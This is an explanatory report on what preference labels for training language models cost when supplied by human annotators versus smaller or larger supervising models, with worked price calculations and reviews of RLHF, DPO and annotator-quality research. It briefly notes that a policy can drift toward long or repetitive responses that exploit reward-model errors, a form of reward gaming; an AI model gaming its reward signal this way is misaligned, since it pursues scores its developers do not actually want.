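# The Cost of Supervising Large AI Models with Smaller Models or with Human Annotators

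## What preference labels are for and who can supply them

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further. Nobody can write a formula that scores responses for many of the qualities developers want, such as helpfulness or tone, but people can usually say which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Such a judgment is called a preference label, and training on labels from people is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

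To get preference labels, a developer can pay people or pay for the computing time of another language model, often a smaller one, that makes the same comparison. The person or model that supplies the judgments is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the supervised model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. When the supervisor is a model, it is called a supervising model, and researchers call its labels and scores AI feedback.

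Developers use preference labels to train for qualities that automatic checkers miss. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often verify answers, and developers then train directly on the results, without having to choose between human annotators and a smaller model. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that such checks capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out safety, tone and style.

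### From two responses to a label

The developer samples two responses to a prompt, often from the model in training or an earlier version of it, and a labeller picks the better one. The developer records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political positions change. A person chose the second answer. The label does not show whether the person chose it for the name or the caution, or how much better it was, which is one reason training takes so many labels.

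Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing an ideal one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that in some domains people also find comparing easier than assigning absolute scores. Labellers can rank more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, they ranked four to nine per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but these share a prompt and are highly correlated, so dividing the price of the ranking by 36 makes the labels look cheaper than they are.

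A language model can also supply preference labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a model instructions, the text and two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. The label is a pair of numbers such as 0.6 and 0.4, which carries more information than a single choice. The order of the candidates affected the result, especially with smaller models, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Each label therefore took two passes through the model, and more computation when the model first wrote out its reasoning.

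### The Bradley-Terry formula

To train on choices, developers have to turn them into numbers. Nearly all of them use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the probability of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

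When the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so preference labels can show that one response is better than another but not whether either is good.

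The developer fits the scores by minimising −log P(winner beats loser), averaged over all labels, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the current scores put A three points ahead of B, a label that prefers A barely moves the scores, while a label that prefers B moves them about twenty times as much. A careless mistake on an easy pair therefore does more damage than a mistake on a close one. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison.

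The formula also assumes that all labellers judge quality on the same scale. But labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores.

### Two ways to train on the labels

The older route goes through a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give any response a numerical score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit that number with the formula above. Reinforcement learning follows. The supervised model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the supervised model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

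average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strictly the second term holds the model back. Without that term the supervised model can drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model, such as long or repetitive text that scores well and that people dislike. The procedure is heavy. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, keeps four models in play: the supervised model, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a further model that estimates future reward.

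*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO for short, which needs no separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the maximisation above. For any given scores, the best possible supervised model has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the score through the probabilities. If p(A) is the supervised model's probability of response A and p₀(A) the starting model's, then

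r(A) = β × log(p(A) / p₀(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is

d = β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]

and the developer can fit the supervised model itself to the labels, with the same loss that would otherwise train a reward model. For example, with β at 1, a model that has doubled its probability of A and halved its probability of B implies an 80% chance that A beats B.

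*Direct Preference Optimization* reported that its method, with almost no tuning, gave results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, but left open how well it works on prompts unlike those in the training data. The comparison is still not settled. Liu and colleagues think an explicit reward model has an advantage when labels are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still performs better despite its complexity, though he admits that the benefit is hard to quantify.

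### Labelling once and scoring continuously

For cost, the more important difference between the routes is when the developer pays for supervision. DPO needs a fixed dataset of labelled pairs, which people can produce over weeks and others can reuse. Reinforcement learning also needs such a dataset if it uses a reward model, and it then needs a score for every new response the supervised model writes during training.

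People can rarely supply those scores. Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari players, called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked people about less than 1% of the system's behaviour, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, and used a learned reward model to score the rest. Text takes longer to judge than their one- to two-second clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected human rankings on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. If scoring each response took one minute, a person would need more than 500 hours to score one pass through those prompts. A training run may involve many passes, and people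 can't score the responses in advance because the model hasn't generated them yet.

A reward model trained on human labels is itself a supervising model. A developer who buys every label from people and then uses reinforcement learning still leaves most of the supervision to a model, so the developer is choosing how much of the supervision people should do.

Labelling a dataset once may also not be enough. As training changes the supervised model, its responses become less like those in the dataset, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. One remedy is to collect comparisons on the newer responses and train a new reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues say can be repeated indefinitely. Lee and colleagues instead prompted a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and used the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities,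 as the reward. This removes the cost of labelling a dataset and training a reward model, but the developer then pays for a language model's judgment on every response. To save computing, they used the smallest model in their experiments to rate the responses.

### Supervisors that are smaller, equal or larger

A supervising model can be smaller than the supervised model, the same size, or larger. Size here means the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the network. It is only a rough guide to how well a model judges.

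Much published work on AI feedback used a supervisor larger than the model being trained. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues labelled with the Large version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained the Extra-Small version. A more capable model should judge better, and the smaller one absorbs some of its ability. But each label takes more computing, and a developer training the most capable model has nothing larger to use. An equal-sized supervisor avoids the need for a larger model or a second family of models, which is why researchers use it to study whether models can improve themselves. Lee and colleagues also tested this approach, using the Extra-Small model to label for a policy of the same size.

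The main reason to use a smaller model as a supervisor is that it costs less, and the savings grow with the number of judgments. If a developer's model is already the largest available, any model used to supervise it must also be the same size or smaller. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a model with 125 million parameters to label data for models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, which are about 10 to 100 times larger.

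One project can involve more than one of these relations. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the Large model labelled the pairs, while the policy and the reward model that scored its responses during reinforcement learning were both Extra-Small. Readers of a cost comparison therefore need to know which of the two supervising models its price covers.

Supervising models that differ in size often also differ in whether they were trained for the task. Tao and Li started from about 100,000 pairs that people had already labelled. They kept the human labels on a share of the pairs, from a sixteenth to a half depending on the run, and used them to train the small model with DPO. Human labels used to train the supervising model are called seed labels. For the remaining pairs, they ignored the human labels, used the small model to compute the DPO score given above for each response, and marked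 the response with the higher score as the winner. They then trained the larger models on the small model's labels.

An LLM judge, by contrast, is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses, with no special training. It needs no seed labels and can start labeling the same day, but it has to be capable enough to judge from instructions alone, which usually means a larger model and a higher price per label. Lambert reports that these judges tend to score lower on tests of reward models than models trained for the task. Tao and Li also compared their small trained model with a prompted GPT-4 and sometimes found the small model to be the more effective supervisor. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small model had been trained on thousands of human labels from the same dataset and GPT-4 had not.

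### How model supervisors came into use

Current methods grew out of robot and game experiments in 2017. Researchers began applying human preference labels to language models in 2019, and by 2022 InstructGPT and ChatGPT had made them standard. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmfulness with the judgments of a model following a short list of written principles, partly to "scale supervision"; people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2023, used no human labels in one arm of their experiments and compared the result with ordinary RLHF. In late 2023 researchers began using small models to label for larger ones, and in 2024 Tao and Li applied this approach to preference labels.

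### The quantities a decision needs

Total spending on a supervisor has a simple form:

total cost = fixed costs + price per label × number of labels

The price per label is the most visible cost, and the one where people and models differ most. Lambert puts a human label in 2026 at a dollar or more and one from a large commercial model at under a cent. Fixed costs, however, can be higher for a model. A team of people needs recruitment, instructions and screening (Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 contractors with a test). A small supervising model needs seed labels, a training run, and audit labels, which are human labels used to check its accuracy, so part of its cost is for human work.

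Quality is harder to put in a formula. The common measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same answer, but two supervisors with the same rate can make quite different mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out random noise but doesn't remove systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, such as a preference for long answers. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit these errors. A label's effective cost is its price adjusted for how much the supervised model learns from it, so a cheap label can have a high effective cost.

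How much each of the other cost terms matters depends on the number of labels. InstructGPT's reward model used rankings on 33,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used roughly a million preference pairs. A developer who needs only a few thousand labels may never recover the cost of training and auditing a supervising model. With continuous scoring, the number of judgments depends on the length of the training run, and total spending on judgments soon exceeds the setup cost.

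## What a human preference label costs

A quoted price for human labels often covers little more than the annotators' pay. The price of a pair that the developer can use in training is closer to

price per usable pair = (minutes ÷ 60 × hourly pay × (1 + platform fee) × opinions per pair) ÷ (share of work spent on new pairs × share of labels kept) + setup cost ÷ number of usable pairs

Delay comes on top of this and is harder to express per label.

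The time a label takes depends on how carefully the developer wants people to read. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Before comparing two summaries, their labellers read each one without seeing the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This takes longer, but it exposes ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would miss.

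Some paid work adds no new pairs. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to compare labellers with one another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report that they excluded quality-control questions and data from poor workers from their experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, so the human cost was higher than their label count suggests.

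Setup costs come before the first usable label. The summarization team did many comparisons themselves, hired a few people to discuss disagreements with, wrote instructions, built a website and paid new labellers to go through training.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a developer wants crowdworkers to compare 20,000 pairs of everyday chatbot answers and doctors to compare 2,000 pairs of medical answers. The crowdworkers earn $20 an hour and take three minutes per pair, while the doctors earn $100 an hour and take ten minutes. In both cases, the platform charges 20%, calibration pairs take up 15% of the work, and the developer discards 10% of the labels. Setup includes two hours of paid training for each of 50 crowdworkers or 20 doctors, plus 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour.

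| Running price per usable pair | Crowdworker | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for one comparison | $1.00 | $16.67 |
| With the platform fee | $1.20 | $20.00 |
| With calibration pairs | $1.41 | $23.53 |
| With discarded labels | $1.57 | $26.14 |
| With setup costs | $2.09 | $32.54 |

Most of these inputs are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with current quotes. The $20 for crowdworkers is what Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid workers from the freelancing platform Upwork in 2021 and 2022 (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The results are at least compatible with the prices Lambert gives for 2026, which start at around $1 per prompt and can exceed $10.

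Both prices are about twice the wage alone. The doctor's label costs about 16 times as much as the crowdworker's, because the doctor earns five times as much per hour and takes more than three times as long. The price also depends on volume. If the developer trained the same 50 crowdworkers but bought only 2,000 labels, setup would add $5.20 to each label instead of $0.52.

### What published prices include

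One often-quoted range, $0.50 to $1.00 per example, comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021), which got its figures from the makers of three datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Examples cost about $0.50 in the oldest dataset, $0.64 in the next and about $1.00 in the third, where annotators had to write examples that fooled a model and many attempts failed. These prices cover writing and validating a short example, which is a different job from comparing two long responses. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) used the lower figure in its own cost comparison and noted that the range excludes indirect costs such as designing the task and building the interface.

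*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) bases its figure of $1.30 per sample on work by Ganguli and colleagues, who paid people to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000. That is $1.54 per attack for the 38,961 attacks in their paper, or $1.33 per sample for the roughly 45,000 samples in the public release. Banerjee and colleagues chose $1.30 as a cautious estimate of what it would cost to commission such data, not as a record of what the datasets in their experiments had cost. The figure covers only annotators' labour.

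Each attack was a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns, and the worker chose the more harmful of two responses after every turn. A four-turn conversation therefore produced four comparisons at less than $0.40 each, though the worker also had to think up and type the attack. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, so $60,000 is close to what the workers alone were paid. Some workers reused templates, which made many attacks redundant and raised the price of each distinct one.

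Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering, model training and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold, to $15 or more per conversation. A developer who wants only labels would need some but not all of that work.

### Contracts and delay

Developers who need many labels usually buy them through a data company. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. At his prices, that would buy 500,000 labels at $1 each or 50,000 at $10. The company delivers the labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still working out the requirements. If a developer discards two of six equal batches, each remaining label costs 50% more.

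Labels can also go unused because a team new to human data isn't ready to train on them when they arrive, but its contract requires it to keep collecting more. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model. He also reports that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

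Waiting for preference labels is expensive because they become less useful as the supervised model changes. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and data companies tend to serve large customers first. If five engineers, each costing $5,000 a week, have nothing else to do during a two-week wait, the delay adds $50,000. That is $2.50 for each of the 20,000 crowdworker labels in the example above, which is more than the label itself costs.

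### Why a higher price does not guarantee better labels

The developer can see which response an annotator chose but not how carefully the annotator read the two. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of moral hazard, because careful reading takes effort from the annotator that the company cannot observe. In many other labelling jobs, such as naming the object in a photograph, a company can check annotators by planting items with known answers. But a preference pair often has no correct answer, because careful people can prefer different responses. Testing the trained model does not identify careless annotators either, since the results reflect everyone's labels at once and come too late.

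In their model, an annotator reads some pairs carefully and chooses response A with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers A. On the other pairs, the annotator chooses either response with equal probability. The developer sees all the labels together and can't tell which ones came from careful reading.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret because very different workforces can produce the same rate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If everyone reads carefully but opinion splits 75 to 25 on every pair, two people agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If instead every pair has an obvious answer that the researchers always find, crowdworkers who read only 26%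 of the pairs and guess on the rest also agree with them 63% of the time. Closer supervision would improve the labels in the second case but do little in the first.

Agreement was higher in OpenAI's summarization data. On the subset with the most labels from researchers, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time over the whole training set. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs.

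Management probably explains part of the gap in agreement rates between the two projects. Anthropic evaluated its crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them on agreement. OpenAI's team tested labellers for speed and agreement, showed them their disagreements, held office hours and dismissed the weakest. It also paid by the hour rather than per item, so labellers earned nothing extra by rushing. But the tasks also differed, so comparing the two rates does not show how much the extra management raised agreement.

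A developer can also change the question annotators are asked. The 2023 paper *Safe RLHF* compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking them separately which response was more helpful and which was safer. The crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Separate questions require two judgments per pair, but the annotator only needs to read the responses once.

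### Paying for effort

Developers usually monitor annotators by comparing some of their labels with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful annotator whose tastes differ from the expert's can look careless. They propose checking whether annotators make the same choice when they see the same pair again. Someone who guesses will do so only half the time. However, the developer has to pay for the repeated labels, and an annotator who always picks the longer response would pass the check without reading either response.

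A company can use the results of such checks to set pay, either through a bonus for annotators who pass a threshold or through pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse, both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it observed quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as the company checks more labels. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under the steadily rising scheme and to a little under half under the threshold bonus. These are mathematical results for large numbers of checks, and they don't specify how large the bonus should be.

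### What a second or third opinion adds

A second label can reveal that people disagree about a pair, and a third can break the tie. If the developer buys three labels for every pair, the cost per pair in the earlier crowdworker example rises from $2.09 to $5.23, because the setup cost stays the same and all other costs triple.

A developer can get the same majority decisions for less money by asking for a third label only when the first two labellers disagree, because a third cannot change the result when they agree. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. At that rate, 28% of pairs need a third label, so the average pair needs 2.28 labels and costs $4.10. For the doctors, the same procedure raises the price from $32.54 to about $66.

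In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers modestly, from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had always been right and the labellers' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have reached 81% (3 × 0.72² − 2 × 0.72³). The shortfall suggests that labellers often made mistakes on the same pairs, or that the researchers' own answers were noisy. Discussion helped much more. Researchers who discussed comparisons with one another agreed about 95% of the time. But discussion takes the time of at least two people, and it may replace real differences of taste with a shared convention.

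For training data, Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful but still worth including, and leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help. Extra labels per pair make more sense for audits, where a human mistake can make a correct supervising model look wrong.

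Developers still cannot ignore label noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite work estimating that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets, and other studies in which noisy or reversed labels made the trained model markedly worse.

### Different kinds of human labels

"Human data" can mean choices made by anonymous crowdworkers, trained contractors, doctors or people using a chatbot at home. It can also mean votes that people cast for other reasons. One dataset that Banerjee and colleagues used took its preferences from existing Reddit data, and it did poorly in their experiments.

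Pay varies just as widely. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, recalls that OpenAI was criticized over workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour labelling data to make ChatGPT less toxic. At $2 an hour, a three-minute task costs $0.10 in pay, a tenth of the $1.00 in the crowdworker example. At the other end, companies were hiring lawyers, doctors and scientists as labellers. The head of CareYaya, a company building an AI trainer for people who care for dementia patients, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed specialists. He was trying to reduce them by recruiting healthcare students and college professors.

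Ordinary users are a much cheaper source of preference labels than hired annotators. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses and asks which is better, and it doesn't pay for the answer. Users also know what they meant by their own questions, while a hired annotator may have to guess. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and the developer cannot check their answers by slipping in test questions or asking them to judge the same pair twice.

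Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful users. The developer generates the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should prefer the stronger model's response more often, while users who click at random will choose each model half the time. In their formula,

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for guessing to 1 for full care. If μ is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of one half. The developer can estimate μ from a few dozen pairs labelled by engineers or language experts, then train only on the choices of users who seem attentive. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the trained models.

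The method needs users who come back often. Over 20 choices, a user who guesses will typically land about 11 percentage points away from 50% by chance, which is too much to separate guessing from a careful user's 70%. Over 100 choices, the typical gap falls to 5 points. The simplest version also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so it can mistake a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style for someone who isn't paying attention.

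## What a label from a supervising model costs

People charge for minutes and models for tokens. Companies that host models charge one price for the tokens a model reads (the input) and usually a higher one for the tokens it writes (the output), both quoted per million. The price of a preference label is

price per label = votes × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The input is the instructions, the prompt and both responses. The output is the verdict and any reasoning the model writes before it. Votes are the number of times the model judges the same pair.

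### A worked example

Banerjee and colleagues report enough detail to check every term. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference labels from a larger open model, Qwen-3-32B, which has 32 billion. In July 2026, the hosting company Groq charged $0.29 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens for Qwen-3-32B.

For the helpfulness task, an 8-billion-parameter model first wrote conversations that each ended in two candidate responses, which cost $15.56. The judge then voted 32 times on each of 105,882 pairs, with the candidates in random order, and the majority decided the label. The votes used 957.73 million input tokens and 1,313.43 million output tokens:

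957.73 × $0.29 + 1,313.43 × $0.59 = $1,052.67

Generation and judging together cost $1,068.23. The team discarded 754 pairs with tied votes, which left 105,128 pairs at $0.0102 each. Judging accounted for more than 98% of the total cost.

Each summarization pair cost $0.0194 to label, almost twice as much as a helpfulness pair. An average summarization vote took 685 input tokens and 676 output tokens, compared with 283 input tokens and 388 output tokens for a helpfulness vote.

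A single helpfulness vote cost $0.00031. With one vote per pair, judging the whole dataset would have cost $32.90 instead of $1,052.67, and each pair would have cost about $0.0005, including generation. For summarization, the cost of judging would have dropped from $2,111.78 to $66, and the cost per pair to about $0.0007.

On average, 91.9% of the helpfulness votes on a pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have given a different label on about 8% of pairs. The other 31 votes per pair cost $1,020 in total, or about $0.12 for each label they changed. A majority label is more stable than a single vote, but it isn't necessarily closer to what people prefer, because a judge with a systematic error will repeat it 32 times.

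With only one vote, the label can depend on the order of the candidates. Two votes, one in each order, would have cost $66 for the helpfulness dataset and shown which pairs are decided by order.

### How size, reasoning and repeated votes change the price

The table below applies four published price lists to the average helpfulness vote. The last column assumes the judge writes a ten-token verdict and no reasoning. The price of the 70-billion-parameter model comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to label German TikTok comments. The GPT-4 price is the one Lee and colleagues used.

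| Judge, host and date of price | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,000 votes with reasoning | 1,000 votes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Groq, July 2026 | $0.05 / $0.08 | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DeepInfra, late 2025 | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.18 | $0.03 |
| Qwen-3-32B, Groq, July 2026 | $0.29 / $0.59 | $0.31 | $0.09 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI, 2023 | $30 / $60 | $31.74 | $9.08 |

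A model's size is a poor guide to its price. On Groq, the 8-billion-parameter model has a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's parameters but costs about a seventh as much per vote. The 70-billion-parameter model costs less than the 32-billion-parameter one because a different company hosts it. Prices also go out of date quickly. Groq has since removed the models and prices in the table from its pricing page.

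Smaller models are usually worse judges. In Lee and colleagues' work on summarization, labels from PaLM 2 Large agreed with human judgments 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small.

Written reasoning can cost more than the rest of a label. Output made up 74% of Banerjee and colleagues' bill for judging helpfulness, and most of it was presumably reasoning, since a verdict needs only a few tokens. Without the reasoning, the same judge would have cost less than a third as much. The benefit of reasoning may be small. When Lee and colleagues asked their judge to reason first, with no worked examples in the prompt, agreement with people rose by 0 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the task and the instructions. With one or two examples, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.2 points on summarization to a loss of 2.4 points on harmlessness. However, their judge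 wrote only 61 tokens on average, and their models were from an older generation.

Worked examples in the prompt also raise the price of every vote by adding input tokens, and they can make the labels worse. With detailed instructions, Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 77.4% of summarization pairs when the prompt had no examples and 69.8% when it had eight.

Taking repeated votes multiplies the whole price of a label. Lee and colleagues had their judge write 16 rationales for each order of the candidates and averaged the results. Agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and four rationales did about as well as sixteen. A developer has to add randomness to the model's writing to get different rationales, and Lee and colleagues suspect this made each one worse. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare their majority labels with human ones, so it is unclear whether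 their 32 votes helped.

### Running the judge on rented hardware

A developer can also run an open model on its own or rented chips. To produce or read one token, a model multiplies each of its parameters by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about two operations per parameter. This gives

operations per label = votes × 2 × parameters × tokens

price per label = operations per label ÷ operations per second × hourly price of the chip ÷ 3,600

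Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer should count only these active parameters.

One helpfulness vote by the 32-billion-parameter judge took 671 tokens, or about 43 trillion operations. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, is rated for up to 312 trillion operations per second. If it runs at 100 trillion, the vote takes 0.43 seconds. Hakimi and colleagues give a rental price of $2.79 an hour for an A100, so the vote costs $0.00033, close to Groq's price.

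Chips often run much more slowly than this. Hakimi and colleagues ran a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, on 25,974 comments. Without reasoning, the job took 2.5 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). If the model used about as many tokens as the commercial model they ran on the same comments, each chip averaged about 23 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the vote above would cost about $0.0015. One cause is that a model writes tokens one at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

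With reasoning switched on, the same job took 26 GPU-hours, and the rental price rose from $7 to $73.

The formula can also overestimate. Hakimi and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to pick out the comments about immigration, and they estimated that it processed 44.5 million tokens. At an A100's rated maximum speed, this should take 5.5 GPU-hours, but the job took 2.2. Either the token estimate was too high or the software processed the instructions once and reused the result for every comment. A judge's instructions are also the same for every pair, so reusing the processed instructions can save a lot of computation. Timing a few hundred pairs gives a better estimate than a formula.

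The judges in these examples were all larger than the models they labelled for. A small trained supervisor is far cheaper to run. Tao and Li's supervisor had 125 million parameters. It needed four readings per pair, because the DPO score compares the trained model with its starting version on both responses. If each reading takes 500 tokens and the chip manages 20 trillion operations per second, 100,000 labels cost about $2. A model this small may use the chip even less efficiently, but at a tenth of that speed the labels would still cost only about $20.

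### Why published comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Human label | Model label | Human price ÷ model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: choose between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Banerjee and colleagues: write a conversation and choose a response | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Hakimi and colleagues: answer two yes-or-no questions about a comment | $0.083 | $0.0011 | 77 |

Lee and colleagues calculated both prices from 2023 price lists. For human labels, they applied Google Cloud's rate for classifying text, about $0.11 per 50 words, to a post and two summaries totaling 304 words. For the model's labels, they counted 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens for each order of the two summaries. They used GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 had produced the labels. They acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts, and the work of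 setting up the model. They also seem to have left out the second time the judge processed the whole prompt, which it did after generating its reasoning and before giving a verdict, with the reasoning attached. At full price, this would raise the cost from $0.06 to about $0.11.

Banerjee and colleagues' price for human labels covers only annotators' labour, and their price for model labels covers only tokens. Neither price includes the cost of staff to set up the work, and the model price also doesn't include any human check of the judge that produced the labels. Two of the researchers did label 50 comparisons per task, but they did so to check a different model, which evaluated the results.

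Hakimi and colleagues compared classification labels rather than preference labels. People and models each decided whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, and the researchers trained small classifiers on the answers. The supervising models were again much larger than the models they supervised. The human price is low because the comments were short, with a median length of 13 words. In the main round, annotators gave 6,650 judgments in 18 paid hours, or about one every ten seconds. The researchers paid £9 an hour plus a platform fee.

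The $0.083 is a price per comment, but 1,200 of the 5,000 comments received three or six judgments each, so the price per judgment was about $0.05. For the model's labels, OpenAI charged $28 for 25,974 comments through a service that halves the normal price if the customer accepts a wait of up to 24 hours. The discount works for a dataset that a developer labels once, but not for scoring during training, which needs results sooner.

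Hakimi and colleagues put the model's cost at roughly a tenth of the human cost, while the prices per label in the table differ by a factor of 77. Their figure compares total spending, $28 for all the model labels and $316 for 3,800 human ones, and doesn't account for the model producing more than six times as many labels.

The human prices in the table differ by a factor of 16, mostly because the tasks take different amounts of time. The model prices differ by a factor of about 50, mostly because of token prices and the number of votes. At the 2026 price of Qwen-3-32B, a label with Lee and colleagues' token counts costs $0.0006, which raises their ratio of human to model price from 11 to about 1,200. Using one vote per pair raises Banerjee and colleagues' ratio from 127 to about 2,800. A developer can't assume that one project's ratio applies to another and should recalculate both prices.

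### Whether cheaper tokens have made labels cheaper

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines came in the last year of its data and may not continue. The analysis covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

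These are prices per token, and newer models often write more tokens. A model that reasons at length can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the models offering the best performance for their price.

Prices fall more slowly for a developer who always buys the current model in the same price class. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These declines are much slower than those in Epoch AI's figures, probably because the models in each class also improve, so buyers get part of the gain as quality. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, found smaller price declines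 among openly licensed models than across the whole market. Developers often choose openly licensed models when they want a judge that doesn't change mid-project.

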